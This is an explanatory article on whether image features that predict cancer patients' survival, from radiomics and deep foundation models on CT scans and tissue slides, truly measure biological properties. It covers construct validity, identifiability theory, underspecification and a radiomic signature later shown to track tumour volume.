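# Whether learned medical-image features that predict patient outcome measure biological properties

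## What does it mean for a learned image feature to measure a biological property?

Hospitals make two main kinds of image of a cancer, scans and tissue slides. Scans, such as computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and positron emission tomography (PET), show the inside of the body as a stack of slices. A scan is made up of small cubes called voxels, and in CT the brightness of each voxel depends on how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays. Tissue slides show cells in a thin section cut from a biopsy or a removed tumour. Laboratories routinely stain the section with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. Researchers have trained models on both kinds of image to predict how long patients survive, whether a tumour returns and whether it carries a particular mutation.

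A feature is a number that a program computes from a medical image. Researchers often describe a feature that predicts patient outcome as a measure of a biological property, such as how heterogeneous a tumour is, how many immune cells have entered it, or how far a tissue has aged. The property that a feature is said to measure is its target property. A feature can rank patients well by outcome even if it doesn't vary with its target property at all, so showing that it measures that property requires evidence beyond the ranking.

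### From image to features

A radiomic feature has a fixed formula. Someone outlines the tumour on the scan, by hand or with software, and a program applies the formulas to the voxels inside the outline. In *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, Neha and Shukla (2026) sort radiomic features into four groups: first-order statistics, such as mean brightness; shape features, such as volume; texture features, which depend on how brightness values are arranged in space; and features computed after filtering the image.

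Contrast is a typical texture feature. The program first sorts brightness into a limited number of grey levels. It then counts how often each pair of levels occurs in neighbouring voxels, and computes

contrast = Σ (i − j)² P(i, j)

where P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs with grey levels i and j. Take a square of four by four voxels, half at level 1 and half at level 5, and compare horizontal neighbours. In a chequerboard pattern every pair differs by 4, so contrast is 16. With all the dark voxels on the left and all the bright ones on the right, only one pair in three differs, and contrast falls to about 5.3. Mean and variance are the same in both patterns. Neha and Shukla describe texture features as quantifying heterogeneity within the region, which is how most of the field describes them.

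The terminology of radiomics makes it easy to assume that a feature computed from an image measures something biological. *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016), the field's reference manual, starts from the medical definition of a biomarker as an indicator of biological or disease processes, then treats "image biomarker" and "image feature" as synonyms. It does not cover the validation of biomarkers. A standardised feature is therefore one that different programs compute in the same way, and it may or may not indicate a biological process.

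A deep feature is a number taken from one of the later layers of a neural network trained for some task. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs suit the task, and nobody assigns the features a meaning in advance. *Prospective validation of multimodal risk stratification using clinical and quantitative imaging features*, a study of spinal surgery, started with 768 deep features for each type of scan and kept five for each, with names such as "CT_AX_Soft_feature_408".

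Many recent studies take their deep features from a foundation model, a network trained on a large number of images without task labels and then reused for many tasks. Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, trained one on more than 137,000 CT studies. They used self-distillation, in which a network is trained to give matching outputs for altered views of the same image. They then froze the network and trained only small models on its features.

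In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) applied radiomics and a foundation model to the same lung cancer patients. Radiomics gave 105 numbers per tumour. The foundation model, Curia, divided each CT slice into 1,024 small squares, or patches, and produced 768 numbers for each patch. The researchers combined these numbers across patches and then across slices, for instance by averaging, into a single list for each patient. Both methods then turned the list into a prediction in the same way, using an ordinary statistical model.

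Slides need more cutting up because they are so large. *Nanopath* (2026), a toolkit for training pathology models, uses 11,368 slides that take up about 13 terabytes, an average of more than a gigabyte each. Software divides a slide into patches, discards those with little tissue and passes the rest through a foundation model one by one. *SCALE* (2026), a study of how to explain slide models, took 156 million patches of 256 by 256 pixels from 11,593 slides, roughly 13,500 per slide, and used the foundation model UNI2-h to turn each patch into 1,536 numbers. The largest slide tested in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026) produced 31,469 patches.

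Survival is recorded per patient, though, and nobody knows in advance which of 13,500 patches are relevant to it. Researchers therefore treat the slide as a "bag" of patches with a single label, an approach called multiple-instance learning. Most survival models for slides use it, according to *Together, Then Apart* (2025). Pooling then combines the patch features into one list, most simply by averaging them. In attention pooling, a small trained module gives each patch a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the slide's features are the weighted sum of the patch features. Training adjusts the module so that the weights improve the prediction. Pooling discards information that matters for interpretation. For example, an average of 0.5 can mean that half the tissue scores 1 and half scores 0, or that all of it scores 0.5.

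### From features to a risk score

In survival studies, some patients are still alive when the study ends, and others move away or drop out. Researchers know only that these censored patients survived at least until their last contact. Ordinary prediction methods do not handle such partial information, and leaving these patients out would bias the result because long survivors are more likely to be among them.

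The usual answer is the Cox model. It concerns the hazard, which is the rate of death at a given moment among patients still alive, and it has the form

hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where the x's are features and the β's are weights that the model learns. The weighted sum is the patient's risk score. In a slide model the x's are the pooled features, or, as in *GCE-MIL* (2026), the network outputs the whole exponent as one number. The exponential of a weight is a hazard ratio. If contrast has a weight of 0.4 per standard deviation, its hazard ratio is exp(0.4), about 1.5, so a patient whose contrast is one standard deviation higher has a hazard about 50% higher at every moment, other features being equal.

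To fit the weights, software takes the exponential of the risk score of each patient who died and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for everyone still under observation at the time of that death. The baseline hazard cancels out. The best weights make these fractions as large as possible, so they give high scores to patients who died while others lived on. Censored patients count in the sum until they leave the study. *A Multi-scale Linear-time Encoder for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) describes a slide network trained directly on these fractions. *NeuroRAD-FM* (2025), a foundation model for brain tumour MRI, uses a Cox model because such models can handle censored patients.

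The standard score for the resulting ranking is the c-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that the risk score puts in the right order. Consider five patients:

| Patient | Months followed | Status at last contact | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | died | 2.1 |
| B | 10 | died | 0.9 |
| C | 12 | alive (censored) | 1.4 |
| D | 20 | died | 1.1 |
| E | 30 | alive (censored) | 0.2 |

Two of the ten pairs, C with D and C with E, can't be compared because C left the study at 12 months and may have outlived either patient. In the other eight, the patient who died first should have the higher score. This is true of B with E, D with E and all four pairs with A, but not of B with C or B with D. The c-index is therefore 6/8, or 0.75; random scores would give about 0.5.

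For yes-or-no questions, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If the question is whether a patient dies within 15 months, A and B are positive, D and E are negative, and C is excluded because the answer is unknown. The positive patient scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is again 0.75.

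Reported values for survival are usually lower. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Prognostic Modelling and Adaptive Treatment Monitoring in Radiation Oncology*, gives a c-index of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 for deep-learning biomarkers from CT. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues reached 0.602 in lung cancer, with a confidence interval from 0.502 to 0.702, and none of the four other foundation models they tested did detectably better than chance. Neukirch and colleagues scored each pipeline by the worse of its results in two patient groups. For two-year survival, the pipeline they recommend as a default had an AUROC of 0.543, and one of the strongest reached 0.616. Radiomic and foundation-model features performed about equally well. These figures are rough because only 63 patients in the external group had usable survival labels. At this level of accuracy, a feature can count as predictive even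 if it is only loosely connected with the disease.

### Four claims about one feature

Suppose researchers find that patients whose lung tumours have high contrast on CT tend to have shorter survival, and report that contrast measures tumour heterogeneity. The association with survival does not by itself establish what contrast measures. Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests in the 1950s. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. This correlation can be reported without deciding what the test measures, but a claim that it measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports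 interpreting a score as a measure of such an attribute. The evidence comes from testing a network of expectations about what the score should correlate with, what it should be unrelated to, and how it should change.

Deciding whether a network measures "heterogeneity" requires a definition, because the word can mean a mixture of dead and living tissue, uneven cell density, or genetically distinct groups of cells within one tumour. Dead tissue is a reasonable candidate for CT because, as *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025) explains, it can appear as a dark area even though individual cells are invisible. The target property here is therefore the patchy mixture of dead and living tissue that a pathologist could score in the removed tumour. Four claims about the network are then possible, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

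The weakest claim is that contrast predicts survival. A hazard ratio or c-index supports it if calculated in patients who were not used for training, preferably from another hospital. Prediction of an external criterion is one of the six kinds of validity evidence that the measurement theorist Samuel Messick distinguished, and according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), it is the one machine-learning practitioners know best. This evidence doesn't involve measuring heterogeneity, so it cannot show that contrast is related to heterogeneity.

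The next claim is that contrast correlates with heterogeneity. Testing this requires measuring heterogeneity by other means, for example on tissue sections from the same tumours. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required the two methods to be as different as possible, because measurements made in the same way can agree because of the method. *Multicollinearity and redundancy of the PET radiomic feature set* (Noortman, Vriens and colleagues, 2025) found that 72 of 105 features had a correlation above 0.9 with some other feature in all five patient groups. Agreement between contrast and another texture feature from the same scan is therefore to be expected, and is almost no evidence about the tissue. For deep features, researchers usually test for a correlation by using a probe, a simple model trained to predict the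 property from the features.

A feature that correlates with heterogeneity may also correlate with many other properties. *Incorporating radiomics into clinical trials*, a consensus statement endorsed by the European Society of Radiology, cites lung cancer studies that link texture and intensity features to the immune system, the p53 pathway, cell cycle control and mutations in the gene EGFR. Features with that many correlates cannot be a specific measure of each. Showing that contrast specifically measures heterogeneity, and not the other properties that occur with it, requires what Campbell and Fiske called discriminant validation. They described a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and generally more strongly with parts of a test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think it measured anything separate from mental alertness.

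Properties other than heterogeneity can explain a tumour's contrast value. Noise makes neighbouring voxels differ, so scanner settings can raise contrast with no change in the tumour. An outline drawn slightly too wide also raises contrast by including dark lung at the edge. Tumour volume is another possible explanation, and later work traced an early radiomic survival signature largely to volume. Suppose, for illustration, that contrast correlates at 0.6 with heterogeneity and at 0.8 with volume, and that heterogeneity and volume correlate at 0.7. If the relations are linear, the correlation between contrast and heterogeneity among tumours of equal volume is only about 0.09. A feature's alignment with its target is the association that remains after allowing for the other properties. No principled threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable overlap with those properties, as *Falsifying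 Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out for one common form of this test, so specificity is better reported as a degree than as a pass or fail.

The most demanding claim is that the model's prediction depends on heterogeneity. Contrast might track heterogeneity fairly specifically and still have a weight near zero in a risk score that also includes volume and a hundred other features. Even if contrast is the model's only feature, the prediction could depend on the part of contrast that reflects noise or volume. Evidence for this claim falls under what Messick called the substantive aspect of validity. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) applies the idea to language models that label text, and requires that the output arise from the process the construct specifies rather than from surface correlates. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take the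 test. With an image model, researchers can change or remove the information about heterogeneity, hold the rest as constant as they can, and see whether the risk score changes.

None of this would show that heterogeneity shortens lives. Fast growth could kill the patient and also make the tumour outgrow its blood supply, so that part of it dies, without the dead tissue affecting survival. Contrast could then predict survival, track the dead tissue specifically and drive the model's risk score, even though making the tumour more uniform would not help the patient. According to the European consensus statement, researchers use radiomic features to describe outcome statistically, without a biological model that could establish cause. Showing cause would require changing the heterogeneity of tumours, in animals or in a trial, and measuring the effect on survival.

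## Why can a model predict outcome well without recovering the factors behind it?

Any feature that improves the ranking of patients lowers a survival model's training error, even if the feature has no effect on survival.

### A texture feature that predicts only through volume

Suppose that patients with larger tumours die sooner and that texture makes no difference to survival. Texture still correlates with volume, because the texture formula gives higher values when the outline contains more voxels. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that volume, texture and risk (how early a patient dies) are jointly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that no patient is censored. The correlation is 0.6 between volume and risk and 0.8 between texture and volume.

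The only link between texture and risk runs through volume, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For normal variables with correlation r, the probability that a feature puts a random pair of patients in the right order is

concordance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Without censoring, this is the c-index, which is about 0.70 for volume and 0.66 for texture. The texture value is within the usual range for deep-learning biomarkers from CT, so a feature with no effect of its own could produce a respectable result.

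The standard check is the partial correlation, which is the correlation between texture and risk among tumours of equal volume:

partial r = (0.48 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0

Suppose true volume correlates at 0.6 with risk and 0.8 with texture, and texture adds nothing once true volume is known. Controlling for volume will show this only if volume is measured well. If the outlines are imprecise, recorded volume might correlate at only 0.9 with true volume, with errors unrelated to texture. Recorded volume then correlates at 0.54 with risk and 0.72 with texture, and the partial correlation between texture and risk, controlling for volume, rises from 0 to about 0.16. In a study of 300 patients, a correlation of that size would usually be statistically significant, and researchers could wrongly conclude that texture predicts survival independently of volume.

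If a different scanner at a second hospital weakens the texture feature's correlation with volume to 0.2, the feature's correlation with risk falls to 0.12 and its concordance to about 0.54, while volume's concordance stays at 0.70. Testing at the second hospital exposes texture as a proxy for volume only because the correlation between them has changed. If the second hospital had the same type of scanner and similar patients, texture would pass the external test with a concordance of 0.66.

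### Training on outcome fixes only the risk score

Most models contain many features, and one might hope that each settles on a separate factor. Take two independent factors, the amount of dead tissue (z₁) and the density of immune cells (z₂), both standardised, and suppose that risk = 2z₁ − z₂. One network might compute exactly these two numbers. Another might compute their sum and difference, f₁ = z₁ + z₂ and f₂ = z₁ − z₂, and weight them by 0.5 and 1.5. The risk score is the same:

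0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 1.5(z₁ − z₂) = 2z₁ − z₂

Each patient gets the same score from both networks, so the networks have the same training error and c-index in any group of patients. But their features mean different things. In the second network, f₁ has a correlation of about 0.71 with both dead tissue and immune cell density. A researcher who had measured only one of these could report f₁ as a measure of it. The positive weight on f₁ is also misleading, because it suggests that more immune cells raise the risk, when in this example they lower it.

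The same trick works for any number of factors. If risk = w·z, a network can replace the factors z with the features Az, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace the weights w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw. The matrices cancel, so the predictions don't change. There are infinitely many such matrices, and a deeper network can also mix the factors in nonlinear ways if its later layers undo the mixing. Developers often penalise large weights, which favours mixtures with smaller weights, but those mixtures need not match the biology.

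A network can also discard the separate factors and keep 2z₁ − z₂ as its only feature. A patient with dead tissue one standard deviation above average and a patient with immune cell density two standard deviations below average then both get the value 2, if each is average on the other factor, and no later analysis of that feature can distinguish them.

### Images alone do not determine the factors

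Foundation models learn from images without outcome labels, so it matters whether the images alone determine the factors. The usual theory treats an image as x = g(z), where z is the hidden factors and g is the unknown process that turns them into an image. The factors are identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one answer, up to harmless changes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which each learned feature is an invertible function of one true factor, though the order and scales are arbitrary. A weaker result recovers only blocks of factors. For example, five features might together carry the information about immune activity, even though none of them represents a particular cell type.

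Identifiability can fail even when g is linear. If two factors are independent and normal with equal variance, their scatterplot is a round cloud that looks the same however the axes are rotated. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that this ambiguity disappears in linear models when the factors are not normally distributed.

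Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for statistically independent factors behind a set of measurements. If g can be any nonlinear function, independence is not enough to identify those factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) proved in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are then always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the construction behind this result, in which one can take any two variables and compute a new one that is independent of the first.

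For example, we can replace each tumour's texture with its percentile among tumours of the same volume. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every volume, so they are independent of volume, and a tumour's volume and percentile together are enough to work out its original texture. Volume and texture percentile could therefore be the two independent factors behind the data. But we could also start from texture and compute each tumour's volume percentile among tumours of the same texture. That pair is also independent and reproduces the data exactly, so independence gives no reason to prefer volume to texture as the underlying factor.

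*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to modern networks. It examined methods meant to "disentangle" images, so that changing one true factor changes one feature. It proved that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new factor depend on every old one. Both sets of factors can generate exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so a method given only images cannot match both.

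The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not rule out recovering the factors behind a particular kind of image. But doing so requires assumptions about both the model and how the images arose. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. Factors in tumours are normally dependent. For example, large tumours often contain more dead tissue. A method that looks for independent factors would therefore tend to find some other pair of quantities instead of size and amount of dead tissue.

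### What extra information would be needed

One remedy is to record an auxiliary variable with each image, such as the patient's age or the time of the scan. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* proves that such a variable can make each factor identifiable up to a possibly nonlinear change of scale. The proof assumes unlimited data, that the factors are independent of one another among cases with the same value of the auxiliary variable, and that this variable has a strong and varied effect on their distributions.

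Clinical records contain many candidates, but it is hard to find one that meets these conditions. Age does not, because tumour volume and dead tissue still go together among patients of the same age. Hospitals differ in their patients, but many hospitals would be needed. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026), which studies how cells respond to perturbations, requires 2d distinct environments plus a reference one to recover d factors individually, so ten factors would need 21 environments. Hospitals also use different scanners and stains, so the process g changes along with the patients, but g is usually assumed to be constant in the theory.

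Interventions provide stronger information, because changing one factor at a time and seeing how the images change would help separate the factors. According to the review of this theory in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), even one perfect intervention on every factor generally leaves the scale of each factor undetermined. Recovering the factors without their scale would still be good enough for most medical purposes. But nobody can change the dead tissue in a patient's tumour without changing anything else, and a drug alters many properties at once. Experiments that switch off single genes in cultured cells come closer, though a gene may also affect several visible properties.

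A third source of information is a pair of related views, such as two scans of one patient or two altered copies of one image. Many foundation models train on altered copies, including the CT model of Moreno-Aguado and colleagues. *DSReg* (2026) states a theorem for one such method, LeJEPA, which predicts the features of one view from those of another. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and normally distributed, and that all carry over from one view to the next to the same degree. Under these conditions, the method recovers the factors up to a rotation. A 45-degree rotation can turn dead tissue and immune cell density into two equal mixtures, like f₁ and f₂ above. It is also doubtful that all factors carry over equally between altered copies, because changing the brightness of a slide may strongly affect apparent staining but not the number of immune cells.

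### What trained classifiers recover

Labels provide information too, and classifiers are the case in which theory has come closest to ordinary practice. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered networks that give class y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the list of features and g(y) is the list of weights for that class. Suppose two trained networks, f and f′, give identical probabilities for every image. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between classes a and b gives

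(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

With M features, M such equations with linearly independent weight differences determine f′ from f. The solution is f′(x) = Af(x) for an invertible matrix A, so each network's features are linear combinations of the other's. M equations require at least M + 1 classes. A network with 768 features would need 769 classes, but a model that predicts whether a tumour carries a mutation has only two classes.

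This theorem compares two networks with each other, while *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's features with the true factors. It assumes that the factors lie on a sphere and that each class is a cluster around its own centre, with the same spread in every class. It also assumes that the centres are numerous and well spread out, and that different factor values never produce the same image. Under these conditions, a network that reaches the lowest possible error recovers the factors up to a linear map, and simulations mostly agree.

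The result also covers training in which each image is its own class and the network must recognise altered copies of it. This gives as many classes as images, so foundation models trained in a similar way may recover more factors than a network trained on one clinical label. If they recover the factors up to a linear map, a linear probe can estimate a factor when there are suitable measurements to train it on. It would still be a mistake to name an individual feature after one factor, because each feature may mix several.

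Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, worked out how much a given set of labels determines. They assume that the image contains complete information about the factors, that the log-odds of the labels are linear in the factors, and that training finds the best possible solution for the whole population. If the network has enough features, they take the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where Az is a linear mixture of the factors and ν(z) is a part that the final layer ignores. The number of independent directions in Az equals the rank of the label weights, which is at most the number of classes minus one. For a yes-or-no label it is one. A 768-feature network trained only on mutation status therefore has a single determined direction, and the training error leaves the other 767 unconstrained. They may still contain useful information, for instance from earlier training, but the mutation label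 does not determine what it is. A survival model with one risk score is in the same position, by the remixing argument above.

Clinical data also fit the other assumptions poorly. A CT scan cannot show individual immune cells, so two tumours with different immune infiltration can look alike. Survival also depends on treatment and other illnesses, which may affect it without changing anything visible on the scan. A sample of a few hundred patients is also much smaller than the whole population.

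Zhou and Klindt also give conditions for recovering individual factors. One way is to have only a few factors active in each image, and labels that depend on enough different combinations of factors to distinguish any two such sparse patterns. This helps explain why sparse autoencoders, which rewrite features as a larger set with few active at a time, can find meaningful units. A single outcome cannot meet the second requirement, because a change in one factor can always offset a change in another, as happened with dead tissue and immune cells when both patients scored 2.

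A model can learn the same feature in every training run without that feature matching a hidden factor. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines features as statistically identifiable if retraining gives the same ones up to a simple transformation, and as structurally identifiable if they match the hidden factors. In the volume and texture example, every training run could produce the same texture feature, which would then be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

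To get from repeatable features to correct ones, Nelson and colleagues assume that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, that a small change in a factor always produces a proportionately small change in the image, and that the network can reconstruct its input perfectly. They applied ICA to the features of a foundation model for microscope images of cells, hoping to separate biology from differences between experimental batches. They then trained a classifier to recognise cells in which researchers had disrupted the gene MTOR, and tested it on batches left out of training. Its AUROC was 0.663 with the original features, 0.679 after a random rotation and 0.705 after ICA. This suggests that ICA found more useful directions than a random rotation did, but it doesn't establish that any direction corresponds to a particular biological process.

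Even if the factors were perfectly identifiable, people would still have to name them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats the "true factors" in identifiability theorems as reference variables for stating which distinctions can be recovered, and does not assume that they are the only correct concepts. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* similarly points out that separated factors do not come with names that people can simply adopt.

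### Equally accurate models can rely on different things

Remixed networks make the same prediction for every image, but models that make different predictions can also score equally well on the available test data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many such models. In the earlier example, if texture correlated at 0.95 with volume, its concordance would be 0.69, compared with 0.70 for volume. Few studies have enough patients to detect that difference, so chance could decide which of the two a model uses.

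In genetics, for example, neighbouring variants are often inherited together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the same clusters of correlated variants. The scores performed about equally well in British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their performance varied much more in participants classed as non-British, and the ranking of the scores in one group was only weakly correlated with their ranking in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

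D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers at the start of the final training stage. The models had similar AUROCs on the standard test set, but their AUROCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, by more than the smaller number of these images would explain (p = 0.007). A parallel test on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between models within some skin types, but only one of the four skin types tested had more variation than sampling noise would readily explain (p = 0.03), and the researchers call these results exploratory.

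Underspecification differs from cases in which the training data favour the wrong feature. In one study of skin cancer, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they found suspicious, and a network relied heavily on the ink. Because the marks helped predict the diagnosis, the most accurate model for those data would use them, and retraining would probably reproduce the fault. With underspecification, retraining can produce a model that relies on something else. Comparing the predictions of models from several training runs on unusual images can therefore reveal underspecification, but it may miss a proxy that all the models use. It also cannot detect remixing, because remixed networks make identical predictions.

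### Whether the image is a cause or an effect of the label

What a feature can reasonably measure also depends on how the labels were made. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled. If so, the image is a cause of the label, as when a radiologist outlines a brain tumour by looking at the scan. A model trained on such outlines learns to draw the boundary where the radiologist would, which may differ from the tumour's true boundary.

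A model that diagnoses melanoma from a photograph of the skin predicts a cause from its effects, which Castro and colleagues call an anticausal task. The disease changes how the skin looks, but editing the photograph would not change a laboratory diagnosis from a biopsy. Diagnosing dementia from brain scans is another anticausal task, and *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) compares the patterns in such scans to symptoms, like the tremor in Parkinson's disease. Predicting a mutation from a tissue slide is also anticausal. A mutation may alter cell shape, growth and immune response together, and a model can use any of these effects. A feature that predicts the mutation might therefore measure immune response, which many other things can also change.

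A patient's scan and survival are linked mainly because the state of the tumour affects both. Survival comes after the scan, so it cannot have caused the image, and editing the image would not by itself make the tumour more or less dangerous. But the image can also affect survival if doctors use it to choose treatment, so a feature could predict survival by picking up what doctors respond to.

Castro and colleagues add the patient's actual anatomy to their diagrams as an unobserved variable, with the image as an imperfect measurement of it. This separates two explanations for the drop in texture's performance at the second hospital. In an acquisition shift, the scanner records the same anatomy differently, and researchers can try to correct for this by standardising the images. In a manifestation shift, the disease takes a different form in the anatomy, and researchers cannot correct for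 this without strong assumptions about the difference. The images alone may not show which shift has happened. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) argues more generally that identifying causal links requires medical knowledge beyond what the images contain.

The way patients enter a dataset can create further associations. In the melanoma example, doctors take a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so lesions with a laboratory diagnosis are not typical of all lesions. Surgery can similarly affect which patients have tissue slides. Suppose surgeons remove large tumours only from patients who are otherwise fit. Tumour size then correlates with fitness among patients with slides, even if the two are unrelated among all patients with the disease. A feature that measures size accurately would also carry information about fitness, and large tumours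 could appear less dangerous than they are.

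## Do radiomic features from scans measure more than tumour size?

One of the best-known studies in radiomics proposed a signature, a small set of features combined into one risk score, as a measure of how heterogeneous a tumour is. More than four years later, other researchers showed that most of the signature's predictive power came from tumour size, much as the texture feature in the earlier example predicts survival only through tumour volume.

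### A signature for heterogeneity

In *Decoding tumour phenotype by noninvasive imaging using a quantitative radiomics approach*, Aerts, Velazquez and colleagues (2014) computed 440 radiomic features from the CT scans of 1,019 patients with lung or head and neck cancer. They reported that a signature of four features captured heterogeneity within the tumour and correlated with patterns of gene expression.

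*Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021) reports that the team chose the four features by sorting the candidates into four groups and taking from each group one that was both stable and prognostic. The intensity feature was energy, the sum of the squared brightness values in the tumour. The shape feature was compactness, which compares the tumour with a sphere. The texture feature was grey-level non-uniformity, which is meant to show how unevenly the tumour's grey levels are represented. The fourth feature was also grey-level non-uniformity, but calculated after a wavelet filter, which separates fine detail from smooth variation.

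Aerts and colleagues fitted a Cox model with these features to data from 422 lung cancer patients. The model's c-index was between 0.65 and 0.69 in three other groups of patients, one with lung cancer and two with head and neck cancer.

The heterogeneity interpretation was plausible. A biopsy samples a small part of a tumour, while a scan covers all of it and could pick up variation that the biopsy misses. The signature also worked on images from other hospitals and in head and neck cancer, even though its weights were fitted only to lung cancer. This would be unlikely if the signature reflected a quirk of one scanner or a peculiarity of lung tumours. Later studies validated it in further groups, including one from Canada and one of 293 German patients.

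In *Defining the biological basis of radiomic phenotypes in lung cancer*, Grossmann, Stringfield and colleagues (2017) compared 636 radiomic features per tumour with gene-expression data from 262 lung cancer patients in North America and 89 in Europe. An algorithm grouped features with the molecular pathways they were associated with, and 13 of these groups were confirmed in the European patients. The three groups that predicted survival all combined features measuring the spread or disorder of brightness with pathways involving the immune system and the tumour-suppressing protein p53. The best single feature in each of the 13 groups predicted whether a pathway was active with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.72.

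Grossmann and colleagues also stained 22 tumours for CD3, a marker of T cells. They picked tumours for which a radiomic feature predicted a relatively strong or weak immune response. The tumours that pathologists scored as rich in CD3 had higher values of the feature (p = 0.008). A similar test of an inflammation pathway in 24 tumours gave a less clear result (p = 0.06).

The staining is valuable because it measures the tissue by a different method. But choosing tumours with high and low predictions makes an association look stronger than it would be among unselected patients, and size could explain some of the other results. Ten of the 13 groups were associated with cancer stage, which depends partly on tumour size. Adding radiomic features to a clinical model with a c-index of 0.65 did not significantly improve it (p = 0.3). In *Rethinking the role of clinical imaging*, a commentary on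 the study, O'Connor (2017) saw potential in radiomics but called for more research before routine clinical use.

### The same accuracy from scrambled scans

In *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019), Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, refitted the four-feature signature to the same 422 lung cancer patients using open-source software and tested it in 527 patients with head and neck cancer. They then repeated the analysis after randomly rearranging the voxel values in each image, leaving the tumour outlines in place. A scrambled image has no meaningful texture, so a signature that relies on texture should perform much worse on it.

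The signature's c-index in head and neck cancer was 0.64 with both the real and the scrambled images, and tumour volume alone also reached 0.64. In lung cancer, the c-index with the scrambled images was 0.60. Welch and colleagues concluded that the signature was a surrogate for tumour volume, and that the intensity and texture values did not matter for its predictions.

Equal c-indices alone would not establish this, because two scores can each get 64% of pairs right while making mistakes on different pairs. But the rank correlations between volume and three of the four features ranged from 0.76 to 0.99. The correlation for grey-level non-uniformity was 0.97 in the lung patients and 0.99 in the head and neck patients, and for its wavelet version it was 0.99 in both groups. According to Putz and Fietkau, adjusting the features for volume weakened both these correlations and the features' ability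 to predict survival.

The formulas explain why. For a tumour of N voxels with brightness values x,

energy = Σ x² = N × (average of x²)

If a tumour doubles in volume and its brightness stays the same, its energy doubles. Energy also depends on scan settings. Halving the slice thickness doubles the number of voxels, so it roughly doubles the energy of the same tumour.

Grey-level non-uniformity is less obvious. The program goes along lines of voxels and counts runs, which are stretches of neighbouring voxels with the same grey level. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the numbers of runs at each grey level, and R is the total number of runs,

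non-uniformity = Σ rᵢ² / R = R × Σ (rᵢ/R)²

A row of six voxels with levels 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 1 has two runs at level 1 and one at level 3, so its non-uniformity is (2² + 1²)/3, or about 1.7. Ten such rows have 20 runs at level 1 and 10 at level 3, which gives (20² + 10²)/30, or about 17. The value is ten times as high, even though the pattern is the same, because there are ten times as many runs.

The second factor in the formula, Σ (rᵢ/R)², describes how unevenly the runs are spread over the grey levels. With 20 grey levels, it can vary by at most a factor of 20, and normally much less. Volume varies more, since a spherical tumour 8 cm across has 64 times the volume of one 2 cm across. Researchers who rank patients by non-uniformity are therefore ranking them mostly by volume. Scrambling the voxels breaks long runs into shorter ones, which increases R, but R still grows roughly in proportion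 to the number of voxels, so the ranking hardly changes.

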